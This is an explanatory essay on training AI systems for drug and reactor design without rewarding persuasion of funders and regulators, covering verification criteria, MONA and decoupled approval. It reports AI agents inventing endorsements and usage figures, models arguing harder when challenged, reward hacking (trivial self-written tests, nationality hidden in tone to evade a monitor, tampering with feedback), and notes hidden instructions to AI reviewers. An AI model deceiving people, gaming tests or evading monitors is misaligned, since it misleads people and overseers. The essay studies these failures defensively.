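Nobody has verified this account. The agent's public record shows 59 hours of continuous activity, and it published the article eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was running on its own. He estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Willison thought an agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do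 it.

The operator had been switching between models from several companies, so the case cannot be attributed to any one model's training. The instructions are a more obvious possible cause.

### A charity's refusal

AI systems can also make false claims to implementers without any sign that they planned to deceive them. In the AI Village, a long-running public project, agents from several companies each have a computer with internet access and share a group chat. Given the goal of reducing global poverty, one of Anthropic's Claude models built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and several Claude models emailed charities to promote it. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* counts about 300 emails that four Claude models tried to send over two weeks, including messages to games journalists for a later project. Most contained factual errors. Only a few dozen reached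 anybody, because most went to addresses the agents had made up.

The one charity that answered, Heifer International, sent two refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this counted as "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the agents told other charities that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that it had adopted the tool, and eventually that it was deploying the tool around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 made the last claim while its notes recorded both the refusal and Sonnet's more flattering version.

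Sonnet's misreading explains part of this, but the emails to games journalists did not start from a misreading. In them, the agents promoted a word puzzle they had built, and they invented testimonials, player numbers and teachers who used it in class. When one agent made up usage figures, the only justification in its written reasoning was that it needed growth figures "to demonstrate relevance".

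Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the Claude models' reasoning. By then, the project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, with no clear case of an agent saying it would lie and then doing so. A reviewer who searches a system's reasoning for a plan to deceive could therefore miss false claims like these. A funder who relied on the Heifer endorsement would still be misled in a way that helped the agent's cause.

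Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful. GPT-5 also sent seven and invented endorsements in some of them. Seven emails are too few for a fair comparison with the Claude models, whose emails about the puzzle were mostly accurate for the first five or ten and less accurate after that. None of the agents was being trained on the replies, so their behavior in the Village doesn't show what they would learn if rewarded for donations or adoption.

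### How persuasive current models are

The maintainers in both software cases refused to give in, and the only charity that answered said no. This is mildly reassuring about implementers, but the matplotlib case became public because the maintainer resisted. A maintainer who had given in to an agent's pressure might never have written about it.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* describes four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The advantage persisted after the experts used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them. Because the experts were the persuaders, the experiments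 do not show how well an expert judge would resist persuasion by an AI.

In a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which logged 4,339 prompts, the professionals checked a model's work. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that when the consultants challenged an analysis, the model argued harder instead of reconsidering, even when it was wrong. According to MIT Sloan, the model first responded to doubts with many statistics and other information supporting its original conclusion, then used more emotional language if the consultant persisted. This is a problem for anyone who tests a design by questioning the AI that produced it, because each question gave the model another chance to persuade. But these tactics alone do not show how many consultants would have decided differently if the model had answered neutrally.

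Much of the other research does not measure decisions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, and it warns that people's ratings of how persuasive a message seems may overstate its effect on what they do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also measured actions, including whether participants signed a petition, donated money or invested a bonus payment. Investing a bonus is the closest of these to a funding decision, though the stakes are far smaller than in a drug trial.

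None of these studies tested professional funders, drug or nuclear regulators, or engineers deciding whether to carry out an AI system's design. They can demand the underlying data, consult colleagues and take months to decide, which should make them harder to mislead than someone in a single conversation. But they depend on the applicant for much of what they know about a new molecule or reactor, and no experiment has measured how much a persuasive system could gain from that.

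## Rewarding a design for passing independent checks

A developer who doubts that funders and regulators can resist a persuasive system can adopt a design-based criterion, which doesn't reward the system for getting their consent. The system then has an incentive to game the tests or influence whoever runs them, so the developer has to choose both carefully.

### Writing the criterion

Before its system proposes anything, the drug company writes down the properties a good molecule must have, how it will measure each one, and how the results combine into a score. The specification might require the molecule to block TNIK at a stated dose, leave 50 related proteins unaffected and do no harm to liver cells in a dish. It should also settle routine details, such as how many times the laboratory repeats each test and what happens if a sample spoils. If staff decide these things after seeing a design,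 they can make choices that favour a design they like, and a system that talks to the staff can help them do it.

Next, the company picks verifiers who gain nothing if the drug goes ahead. A laboratory that hopes to manufacture the drug later has a reason to favor it, so a different laboratory should run the tests. That laboratory needs only a vial and a code number, not the system's summary, a sales forecast or an argument that this molecule is the best so far. Some designs do need text, such as a reactor's operating procedures. The company can then impose a fixed template of drawings, quantities and units, and delete whatever falls outside it.

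The verifier records the score before the design reaches investors or regulators, and the company treats that score as final. Otherwise an investor's enthusiasm could influence the score, and the system would be rewarded for creating that enthusiasm. Training on judgments made before a design is carried out requires the same order of events.

Ignoring later adoption is harder than it seems. The company must not raise the score when the drug finds a backer or lower it when it doesn't. It must also keep funding figures away from the people who choose between trained versions of the system.

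### How far words can sway each kind of verifier

Verifiers differ in *leakage*, the degree to which a system's own report changes the verdict by which that report is scored.

| Verifier | What it examines | Where words can still get in | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A precise statement and every step of its proof | The wording of the statement | Whether the statement fits the real device |
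| Simulation | A computer model of the design | Assumptions and input values | Physics that the model omits or gets wrong |
| Laboratory assay | A physical sample | The choice of test conditions | Everything outside the dish |
| Blinded replication | Coded samples in a repeat of the experiment | The experimental plan | Errors common to both experiments |
| Expert panel | Documents, drawings and test results | Almost anywhere | Questions the panel does not think to ask |

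A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so persuasive writing can't change the result. It could confirm, for example, that a reactor's control software never opens two particular valves together. But somebody must first turn "safe" into a precise statement, and a system that writes the statement itself can choose one that is easy to prove and has little to do with safety.

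Simulations can test more of a design, but their inputs are a weak point. If the system supplies the values for pipe friction or fuel purity, an optimistic figure can help the design pass, much as persuasive wording can win over a human reviewer. The company should take those values from a source that the system cannot edit. It should also set the temperature and concentration for a laboratory assay.

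In a blinded replication, a second team repeats the main experiment on coded samples, some from the new design and some from an ordinary alternative. The team learns which is which only after reporting its results, so even members with strong opinions about the design can't act on them.

An expert panel can consider things no assay covers, such as whether a tired operator would misread a control screen. But its members can be persuaded like anyone else, so the company should give the panel only questions that no other verifier can answer. The company can also test the panel by mixing in decoys, which are designs with known flaws written up in the same template as the real ones. If the panel passes many decoys, its verdicts on the real designs are unreliable.

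### NuScale's certified reactor

NuScale Power's small reactor design passed a demanding regulatory review, but the company later lost its first customer for it. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Certifies First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2023), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the company's application in March 2018, finished its technical review in August 2020 and published the rule certifying the design in January 2023. Utilities could then cite the certified design when applying for a licence to build and run a plant.

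That November, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the plant they had planned in Idaho. *Biden's clean energy agenda suffers a big blow* (McDermott and Daly, 2023) reported that costs had risen more than 50% in two years, to $89 per megawatt-hour. Most of the local power providers that might have signed up did not want the risks of a first-of-a-kind project. Neither party blamed the reactor's safety. The same design work would have earned an AI system a reward if the criterion was certification, but not if it was a finished plant.

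The NRC had certified a 50-megawatt module, but the cancelled Idaho plant was going to use six 77-megawatt modules, according to World Nuclear News' *Idaho SMR project terminated*, and NuScale was still seeking approval for that version. The two versions are easy to confuse, and World Nuclear News' *ENTRA1 teams up with Sargent & Lundy for SMR deployment* (2026) attributes the 2020 approval to the 77-megawatt module. A company that rewards passed checks should store the exact design file with each verdict, so that the score is not applied to a later version.

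The next customer's experience shows why rewarding a system for an investment decision can be premature. *Final Investment Decision taken for Romanian SMR project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that shareholders of the Romanian operator Nuclearelectrica approved a "Final Investment Decision" for six NuScale modules in February 2026. A system rewarded for that decision would have received its reward then. By October, the company said that more than 80% of the conditions attached to the decision remained unmet and that it would reassess which reactor technology to use, according to *Romania's SMR project with NuScale hits deadlock* (nuclear-news, 2026), which reposts a Romania Insider article.

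A reactor with a construction permit can be just as far from operating. In September 2026, the NRC issued a permit for a rival small reactor, the BWRX-300, at Clinch River in Tennessee. The utility had not announced a construction date and was still negotiating how to share the cost, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026).

### Aducanumab's approval

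Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, won approval while experts still disputed whether it helped patients. Biogen had stopped its two large trials in March 2019 after an independent committee's analysis indicated that they were unlikely to succeed. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) note in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* that only one of the trials eventually gave a statistically significant result.

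*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, covers what happened next. It documents at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between Biogen and the FDA in one year. Biogen and the FDA also wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, and FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into Biogen's section. The FDA's internal review concluded that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the advisers' meeting were appropriate, but that the joint document was the wrong approach because the agency's own offices disagreed so much.

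None of the advisers voted to recommend ordinary approval, and in April 2021 an expert council inside the FDA was also unfavourable. The agency had spent nine months considering the drug under the ordinary standard. It then switched to accelerated approval, which accepts an indirect sign of benefit, in this case a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain associated with Alzheimer's. After three weeks of review under the new standard, the FDA approved the drug that June.

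An AI system would have been rewarded if the criterion had been approval or plaque removal, but not if it had been a favorable vote from the advisers or success in both trials. The FDA changed the measure after seeing the results, which a specification fixed in advance would have prevented.

This was not the only such case. In *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found concerns in only three of them. In two of the three, the FDA had evaluated analyses that were not in the company's original plan. It approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisers or both.

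Approval did not secure adoption of aducanumab either. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in certain trials (AJMC, 2024). In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop developing and selling the drug, and said that safety and efficacy were not the reason (Alzheimer Europe, *Biogen discontinues development and sales of aducanumab for AD*, 2024). It also decided to end the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit (Meglio, *Biogen Walks Away From Aducanumab to Prioritize Lecanemab and Alzheimer Disease Pipeline*, 2024). Both the approval and the withdrawal are therefore poor evidence of whether aducanumab worked.

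### When a system can keep trying

Even an honest test makes random mistakes. Suppose a useless design passes with probability 0.05. Out of 100 useless submissions, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If a pass earns a reward *R* and each try costs *C*, submitting a useless design pays whenever

0.05 × *R* > *C*,

which means whenever the reward is more than 20 times the cost of a try.

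Bates and colleagues apply this reasoning to drug companies that know whether their products work and face a regulator that doesn't. In their example, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. If the trial passed only 0.5% of ineffective drugs, the company would again expect to lose $5 million, even with approval worth $1 billion.

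Their general rule is that a useless product's expected reward must not exceed the cost of the trial. When the reward is all or nothing, this becomes

*α* ≤ *C* / *R*,

where *α* is the chance that a useless product passes. They prove that a regulator who has no idea how many applicants have useless products gets the best worst-case result from contracts that obey the rule, and only from those.

They also worked out what a company could expect to gain by putting a placebo through three simplified versions of FDA review, assuming trials cost $50 million.

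| Approval rule | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1bn | Worth $10bn | Worth $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
| One trial, stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

The last rule is looser than normal FDA practice, but Bates and colleagues cite aducanumab as a drug that was actually approved on evidence that weak. Biogen estimated in its own documents that the drug's potential peak revenue was $18 billion a year, according to the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. That figure suggests how much a company with a useless drug could gain under such a loose standard, though it does not suggest that Biogen thought its own drug was useless.

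In these examples, only the cost of a trial deters a company with a useless drug. AI systems can produce designs for almost nothing, so the threshold has to fall with the cost. If producing and submitting a design costs $100 and a pass is worth $10 million, a useless design must pass no more than once in 100,000 tries. In training, the system often bears none of the cost of another attempt, because the company covers the testing. With *C* at zero, a test can satisfy the rule only if it never passes a useless design.

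The developer can again discourage useless submissions by deducting points for every submission. Suppose a pass earns one point and each submission loses 0.06. A useless design that passes 5% of the time then loses 0.01 points on average, while a good design that passes 80% of the time gains 0.74. This works only if the system may decline to submit and score zero. If it must submit a design every time, the deduction lowers every score equally and leaves the incentive unchanged. The deduction must also apply to private attempts, because a system with its own copy of the test could otherwise run 10,000 designs through it and submit only the luckiest.

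Requiring designs to pass a second independent test also helps. It cuts the expected number of false passes in 100 useless submissions from 5 to 0.25, but lowers the share of good designs that pass from 80% to 64%. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model a regulator who must balance these two errors while anticipating that the threshold will affect which companies apply.

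Repeating a test only protects against random errors. A design that exploits a flaw in the test will pass again the second time. Training makes this worse because exploiting a flaw earns reward every time, so the system can learn to do it, while random errors follow no pattern it could learn. A 5% error rate measured on ordinary designs may therefore greatly underestimate the error rate on designs that a system has optimised against the test.

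When evidence builds up over months, an applicant can also game the test by stopping the experiment when the results happen to look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the rule to this case. It uses a running measure of evidence that, for a useless product, has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching a level *a*, no matter when the applicant stops. A reward of *r* points at that level therefore averages at most *r*/*a* points for a useless product. The developer can offer several rewards as long as their *r*/*a* values add up to no more than the entry charge, so with no entry charge it can offer none. With a charge of 10 points, it could award 50 points when the evidence reaches 10 and another 100 when it reaches 20, since 50/10 + 100/20 = 10.

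### Keeping the verifier's pay separate from the verdict

None of this arithmetic holds if the verifier wants the design to pass. US drug regulation addresses this problem for clinical investigators, the doctors who run trials. Part 54 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) covers any payment to an investigator that could be larger if the study turns out well than if it turns out badly, as well as certain financial interests in the product or the study's sponsor. According to FDA guidance, an applicant must either certify that no such payments or interests exist or disclose them.

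The rule does not forbid these arrangements. The trade magazine MD+DI explains that the FDA decides case by case how to handle them, and that companies should be ready to show that the money did not affect the result. Under the text on eCFR, the FDA weighs the disclosures together with the study's design and what its inspectors find on site.

Requiring disclosure of financial conflicts of interest makes sense for a regulator that receives finished studies from companies it does not control. An AI developer chooses its own verifiers, so it can prevent such conflicts by paying a flat fee in advance and excluding anyone who holds shares in the project. Repeat business is harder to deal with, because a laboratory may be lenient with a client in the hope of another contract. Assigning designs to laboratories at random would weaken that motive.

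When the verifier is an AI model, its training reward serves as its incentive, as pay does for a human verifier. A verifier trained on past funding decisions would give high scores to whatever persuaded people, just as a program that forecasts approval would, so the company should train it on test results instead.

### What the checks miss

A system gets no reward for a property that nobody tests, and it may sacrifice that property to score higher on other tests. A molecule could bind TNIK well but break down after a week on the shelf. The plaque measure used for aducanumab had the same kind of gap, because less plaque does not guarantee better memory. The developer can add tests as it discovers such gaps, and it need not show the system all of them, because a sealed list of tests still counts as fixed in advance.

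Another problem with simulators is that searching for the best score also finds their largest errors. If 10,000 reactor cores would all peak at 900 degrees, and a simulator's estimates are typically off by 20 degrees in either direction, with random errors that follow a bell curve, the best-looking core will appear to peak at about 823 degrees even though it runs no cooler than the others. Running the finalists on a second simulator, built by a different team from different data, would expose most of this error. Physically testing a few finalists would catch some of the errors common to both simulators.

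Even with the template, a system can try to persuade reviewers by choosing reassuring names for components, putting its best drawings first and giving precise figures only where they make the design look good. If the reviewers are AI models, a comment hidden in a design file could contain instructions to them. To limit this, an editor who knows nothing about the project can rewrite every submission in one plain style before the panel sees it. The panel should also put its questions to the company's engineers instead of the system, because the model in the consultants' study argued harder when they challenged it.

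### Making cost and buildability testable

The company can include cost and ease of construction in the specification, provided it states them as facts about the design that somebody can check. Otherwise, an engineer might object that a criterion that ignores adoption ignores part of quality, because a reactor nobody can afford is not a good reactor. NuScale's Idaho project gives that objection some support.

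For a reactor, an independent estimator could price the parts list from a price book that the company fixed beforehand. The specification could require that at least two existing suppliers be able to forge the largest component. A fabricator could build one section from the drawings without consulting the designers. For a drug, the company might allow no more than eight synthesis steps and require a tablet that keeps for two years at room temperature.

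"Utilities will sign up" and "the NRC will approve it" are predictions about people, and writing either into the specification would make the reward depend on implementers again. Instead of NRC approval, the company can specify the temperature and radiation limits that the NRC applies, and have someone outside the agency check the design against them.

Cost estimates are still among the weaker checks. The Idaho project's estimate must have been below $60 per megawatt-hour in 2021, so it would have passed a $70 ceiling then, but it reached $89 two years later. Scoring the estimator's pessimistic figure instead of the central one would help, as would holding interest rates and material prices constant, since no design can control them.

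Some reasons for refusing a design cannot be written into a specification. The Idaho subscribers did not want to go first, and requiring components with a long operating record would have only partly addressed that worry. So a developer that uses a design-based criterion will sometimes reward a sound design that nobody wants. Its managers can still decline to pursue that design, as long as their refusal does not affect the system's score.

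## Training on judgments made before a design is carried out

Independent checks work best on a finished design. But a project may also need a system that works with people for months, asking suppliers for data, answering an investor's questions and revising the design after a regulator objects. If training adds up rewards over the whole project, the system is rewarded for sending an email based on everything that followed, including the money the email brought in. A developer can prevent this by having someone judge each step before anyone acts on it, and basing the reward for that step only on that judgment.

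### Auditing the next step

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, describes a version of this idea that he learned from Holden Karnofsky, who got it mainly from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His example is a system asked to find a cheaper way to make lidar, the laser sensor some cars use to measure distances.

The system first thinks in isolation, unable to send data out or talk to anyone, though it may read a stored copy of the internet. It then proposes a step, such as listing the technical approaches to lidar and the parts each one needs. It can also propose something a simple script could do immediately, such as sending a particular email to a particular address.

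Usually the step the system proposes goes ahead. Occasionally the developers freeze the system before the step begins, and auditors judge how good the proposal looks, perhaps by comparing it with alternatives. Their judgment is the only training signal. The training algorithm applies it only to the thinking the system has done since the previous step ended, and treats everything earlier as fixed.

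Suppose the system proposes an email asking a lens supplier for a discount. The supplier's reply will affect what the system does next, but it never changes the email's score. If the email misleads the supplier into lowering the price, training does not reward the deception for having worked, even if the auditors never notice it.

Byrnes would let the system brainstorm for five hours in ways no human could follow, as long as it did so in isolation. Ought's version of process supervision is stricter, because it relies on people understanding the reasoning at each step.

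Byrnes compares the resulting motivation to that of someone who believes, while writing every email, that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then judge the unsent email. A system that had fully absorbed this training would care about an investor's reaction only because the auditor might predict it, whereas even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting.

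### MONA's objective

A team at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method and tested it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, named the method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a system on rewards. Let *rᵢ* be the reward at step *i*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

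*rᵢ* + E[*γ* *rᵢ₊₁* + *γ*² *rᵢ₊₂* + …],

with the sum running to the end of the task. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An early action therefore gets credit for anything good that happens afterwards.

Myopic training keeps only *rᵢ*. That cuts off the credit for later reactions, but it also leaves the system with no reason to take a step that pays off later, such as ordering a toxicity test. MONA restores the reason by adding an approval term. The system maximises

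*Iᵢ* + *Aᵢ*,

where *Iᵢ* is the immediate reward and *Aᵢ* is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects of the whole task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human ratings or even a research team that spends weeks on the question. The overseer must not look at what the action actually led to.

In an invented example, a system can send an investor either a plain letter or a slanted one that hides a side effect. A reviewer reads both beforehand, misses the omission and scores each 0.6. The plain letter has a 20% chance of winning funding and the slanted one 50%, and funding later adds one point of reward. With *γ* at 1, ordinary training adds the expected later reward to the reviewer's score, so it values the plain letter at 0.8 and the slanted one at 1.1, and favours the second. MONA uses only the reviewer's score, so it favours neither. But if the slanted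 letter reads better and the reviewer gives it 0.7, MONA favours it too.

Farquhar and colleagues state the general result in terms of control incentives (Theorem 3.1). When a system trained with MONA takes action *i*, it has a control incentive on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. A system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also has control incentives on later states and rewards.

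The proof uses the path test for causal influence diagrams. Under ordinary training, arrows lead from the action to the immediate state and then to each later state, and every state has an arrow to a reward that counts for the action. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, because the investor still reads the letter, but no arrow leads from those states to a reward that counts for the action.

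This protects implementers only if they react after the step has ended, so the developer has to define a step carefully. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the system receives a reward or a response that it could act on. A developer who treated six months of emails with an investor as a single step would let the investor's replies affect the reward again. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps short enough that the overseer can judge them accurately and no single step can do unacceptable harm. In a drug project, the step should end before the letter to the investor goes out, and the immediate reward must not depend on the investor's answer.

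### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial tasks in which a system could cheat over several steps. In each main comparison, the two training methods used the same rewards but differed in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a solution. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The solution's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model therefore wrote part of its own success criterion, as a drug-design system would if it drafted the trial plan for its own molecule. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it already coded too well for training to show much improvement.

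After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the numbers one to five, already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but did better on those tests, and it solved the sorting problem with Python's built-in sort function. Both models had tried writing trivial tests during training, so the MONA model's better results were not due to never having discovered the trick.

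In the second task, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that income minus expenses predicted the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. The right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones.

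The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher with very little disposable income as having a very low debt-to-income ratio and a stable job. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the low margin needed careful consideration. Switching the nationality labels sharply reduced this model's score but left the MONA model's unchanged. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

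The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid nationality in its tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. If so, leaving out the penalty may not prevent coded messages.

In the third task, Camera Dropbox, a system pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid. The researchers wanted it to push in only one, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. But each box earned a point, so the system could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. The researchers varied how many future steps counted. Looking further ahead made cheating more common, but it helped the system finish the task when the approval was inaccurate.

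*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final cheating rates for a neural-network version, using the original team's released data. The ordinarily trained system cheated in 91.5% of cases, and the MONA system in none. In another run, the original team took a system that always cheated and continued training it with MONA. The system stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour, which is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just make the system less likely to discover the cheat.

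### When a frozen model finishes the task

An overseer who has to guess how useful a step will be might prefer to try it and see. Farquhar and colleagues tested one way of doing this in the loan task. A model whose weights stayed fixed read each summary and made the loan decision. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

The cheating came back even when a separate, frozen model made the decision. The system in training couldn't arrange a code with its own later self, because the frozen model made the decision and couldn't learn a code. Instead, the system learned to write gloomier summaries for English applicants. The frozen model, which already responded to tone, rejected those applicants without needing any information about their nationality.

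In a related test, the researchers gave summaries from the ordinarily trained model to a frozen model and compared the two models' decisions. Early in training, the frozen model scored nearly as well as the trained one, so the trick initially needed little cooperation and relied on reactions the frozen model already had. The gap later widened as the trained model developed a code that it could read better than the frozen model could.

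A drug company might be tempted to use the same arrangement to protect real investors, rewarding its system whenever a fixed model of an investor agreed to fund a proposal. Real investors would then have no effect on the score, but the system would have the same incentive to persuade the simulated one. A phrase that worked once would keep working because the model would not change. If the simulation was realistic, the phrases would probably work on real investors too, so a more accurate simulation could give the system better practice at manipulating them.

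The problem comes from simulating a person who reads the system's words and makes a decision. The system can't persuade a simulation of coolant flowing through a reactor, although that simulation also has errors. The company could leave less room for persuasion by giving the simulated investor only a fixed template of measurements. That may not be enough on its own, because the loan summaries conveyed their hidden message through which ordinary financial facts they emphasized.

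Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of setting approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets approval | What the system can still gain by |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Proposing steps that the overseer could build on |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the system carries on | Proposing steps that look useful to the overseer |
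| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Using tricks that the forecaster foresees and the overseer does not |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality | Nudging the overseer's later choices |
| Lets the system finish the task in a simulator | Exploiting anything that works in the simulator |
| Lets the system finish the task in the real world | Doing anything that ordinary training would reward |

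They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and their main experiments used it. The prediction market has a less obvious weakness. Traders who spot the hidden nationality in a loan summary will correctly predict a high score and bid the price up, and the overseer will then approve the summary without learning why the price is high. A program that forecasts drug approvals has the same weakness.

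### Asking about one action while taking another

An overseer may be unable to judge every step before it happens. If the overseer scores a step afterwards, the step can distort its own score, for example by putting the overseer in a generous mood. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way around this several years before MONA. In each situation, the system draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one and asks the overseer to score the other. Training then uses that score to adjust the probability of the action that was scored.

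Suppose a system can do honest work, which deserves a score of 1, or flatter the supervisor, which deserves 0. Flattery improves the supervisor's mood, which raises the next score by 5, whichever action is being scored. Under ordinary training, flattery earns 5 and honest work earns 1. Now suppose the system chooses the action it carries out and the action to be scored independently, picking each option half the time. The mood bonus then adds an average of 2.5 to both scores, so honest work earns 3.5 and flattery earns 2.5. Honest work scores 1 point higher, which matches the difference between the deserved scores.

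The general proof is short. Let *k* be the action the system asks about, *δ*(*k*) its true score, and *c* the distortion caused by the action the system carries out. Let *π*(*k*) be the probability of choosing *k*. The average change that training makes to the system's settings is proportional to

E[(*δ*(*k*) + *c*) ∇log *π*(*k*)] = E[*δ*(*k*) ∇log *π*(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log *π*(*k*)].

Here ∇log *π*(*k*) is the direction in which the settings must move to make *k* more likely. The average of *c* comes out as a separate factor because the system drew the two actions independently. The last factor is zero, so only the true scores are left. It is zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so the system can make some actions more likely only by making others less likely.

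The team tried this in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built to study tampering. Most simulators send the reward through a channel that the system can't touch. REALab instead stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the system can push. The blocks represent feedback that a system can influence, including a person's. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games because such a user's wishes are easier to predict and satisfy.

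The system's real task was to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door. The table gives results for one family of algorithms and the comparison systems.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic training on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
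| The same, with separate sampling | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the system can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopic training produced most of the improvement. Systems trained this way threw a block if they came across one on the way to an apple, but they did not look for blocks. Separate sampling reduced tampering to the level of a system that had no reason to tamper. In a second family of algorithms, it cut the tampering rate from 26% to 12%.

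The penalty failed even though its detector stopped 98% of episodes when the system had not trained against it. A system that did train against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. A company that penalises its system whenever a filter finds manipulative language should expect something similar.

Uesato's and Kumar's teams used a program as the supervisor, and it had enough information about the task to give accurate approval. The proof also assumes that the distortion is the same whichever action the supervisor is asked about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", each of which raises the score only when the supervisor is asked about that action.

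Persuasion about a design usually improves the reader's opinion of that design only, as when a letter praises molecule A. Suppose that promoting molecule A deserves a score of 0 and honest work deserves 1, and that promoting A adds 5 to the score for promoting A but nothing to the score for honest work. If the system promotes A with probability *p*, promoting A scores 5*p* on average and honest work still scores 1. Promotion scores higher when *p* is above 0.2, so training makes it more common above that level and rarer below it.

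Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee can still hold if such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work. Language models are already practised in persuasion, so they could easily take such actions too often from the start. And if the system also writes the argument for the action it asks about, that argument can sway the supervisor during scoring, even if that action is sampled separately from the one the system takes.

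### The judge is still worth persuading

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA leaves an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. Byrnes agrees that audits train a system to manipulate the auditors. He expects the system to begin with clear explanations of why each step makes sense. These would gradually become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors can't check.

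He also thinks this is much less bad than a system that manipulates its auditors into helping it escape, and he accepts Karnofsky's argument that making proposals look better than they are will not by itself lead to an AI catastrophe. This is less reassuring for a drug company, because a proposal that looks better than it is may be the main thing that can go wrong. The company still gains something if the incentive is to influence auditors instead of the people who carry out the designs, since it can train and rotate its auditors.

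*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) confirms that scoring one step at a time does not stop a system from gaming its judge. It reports training against a reward model, a program that has learned to score replies, both one reply at a time and over whole conversations with simulated users. In both cases, the reward model's scores kept rising, while results on a separate evaluation improved at first and then fell. The model used some of the same tricks in both, including asking several questions at once and offering the user a list of options.

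*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a cruder trick. A language model was trained to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's actions, and another model judged the predictions. The model in training raised its score by praising its own work. In response, the developers based part of the reward on a rule-based check that the judge could not affect, and separated the prediction from the surrounding text before judging it.

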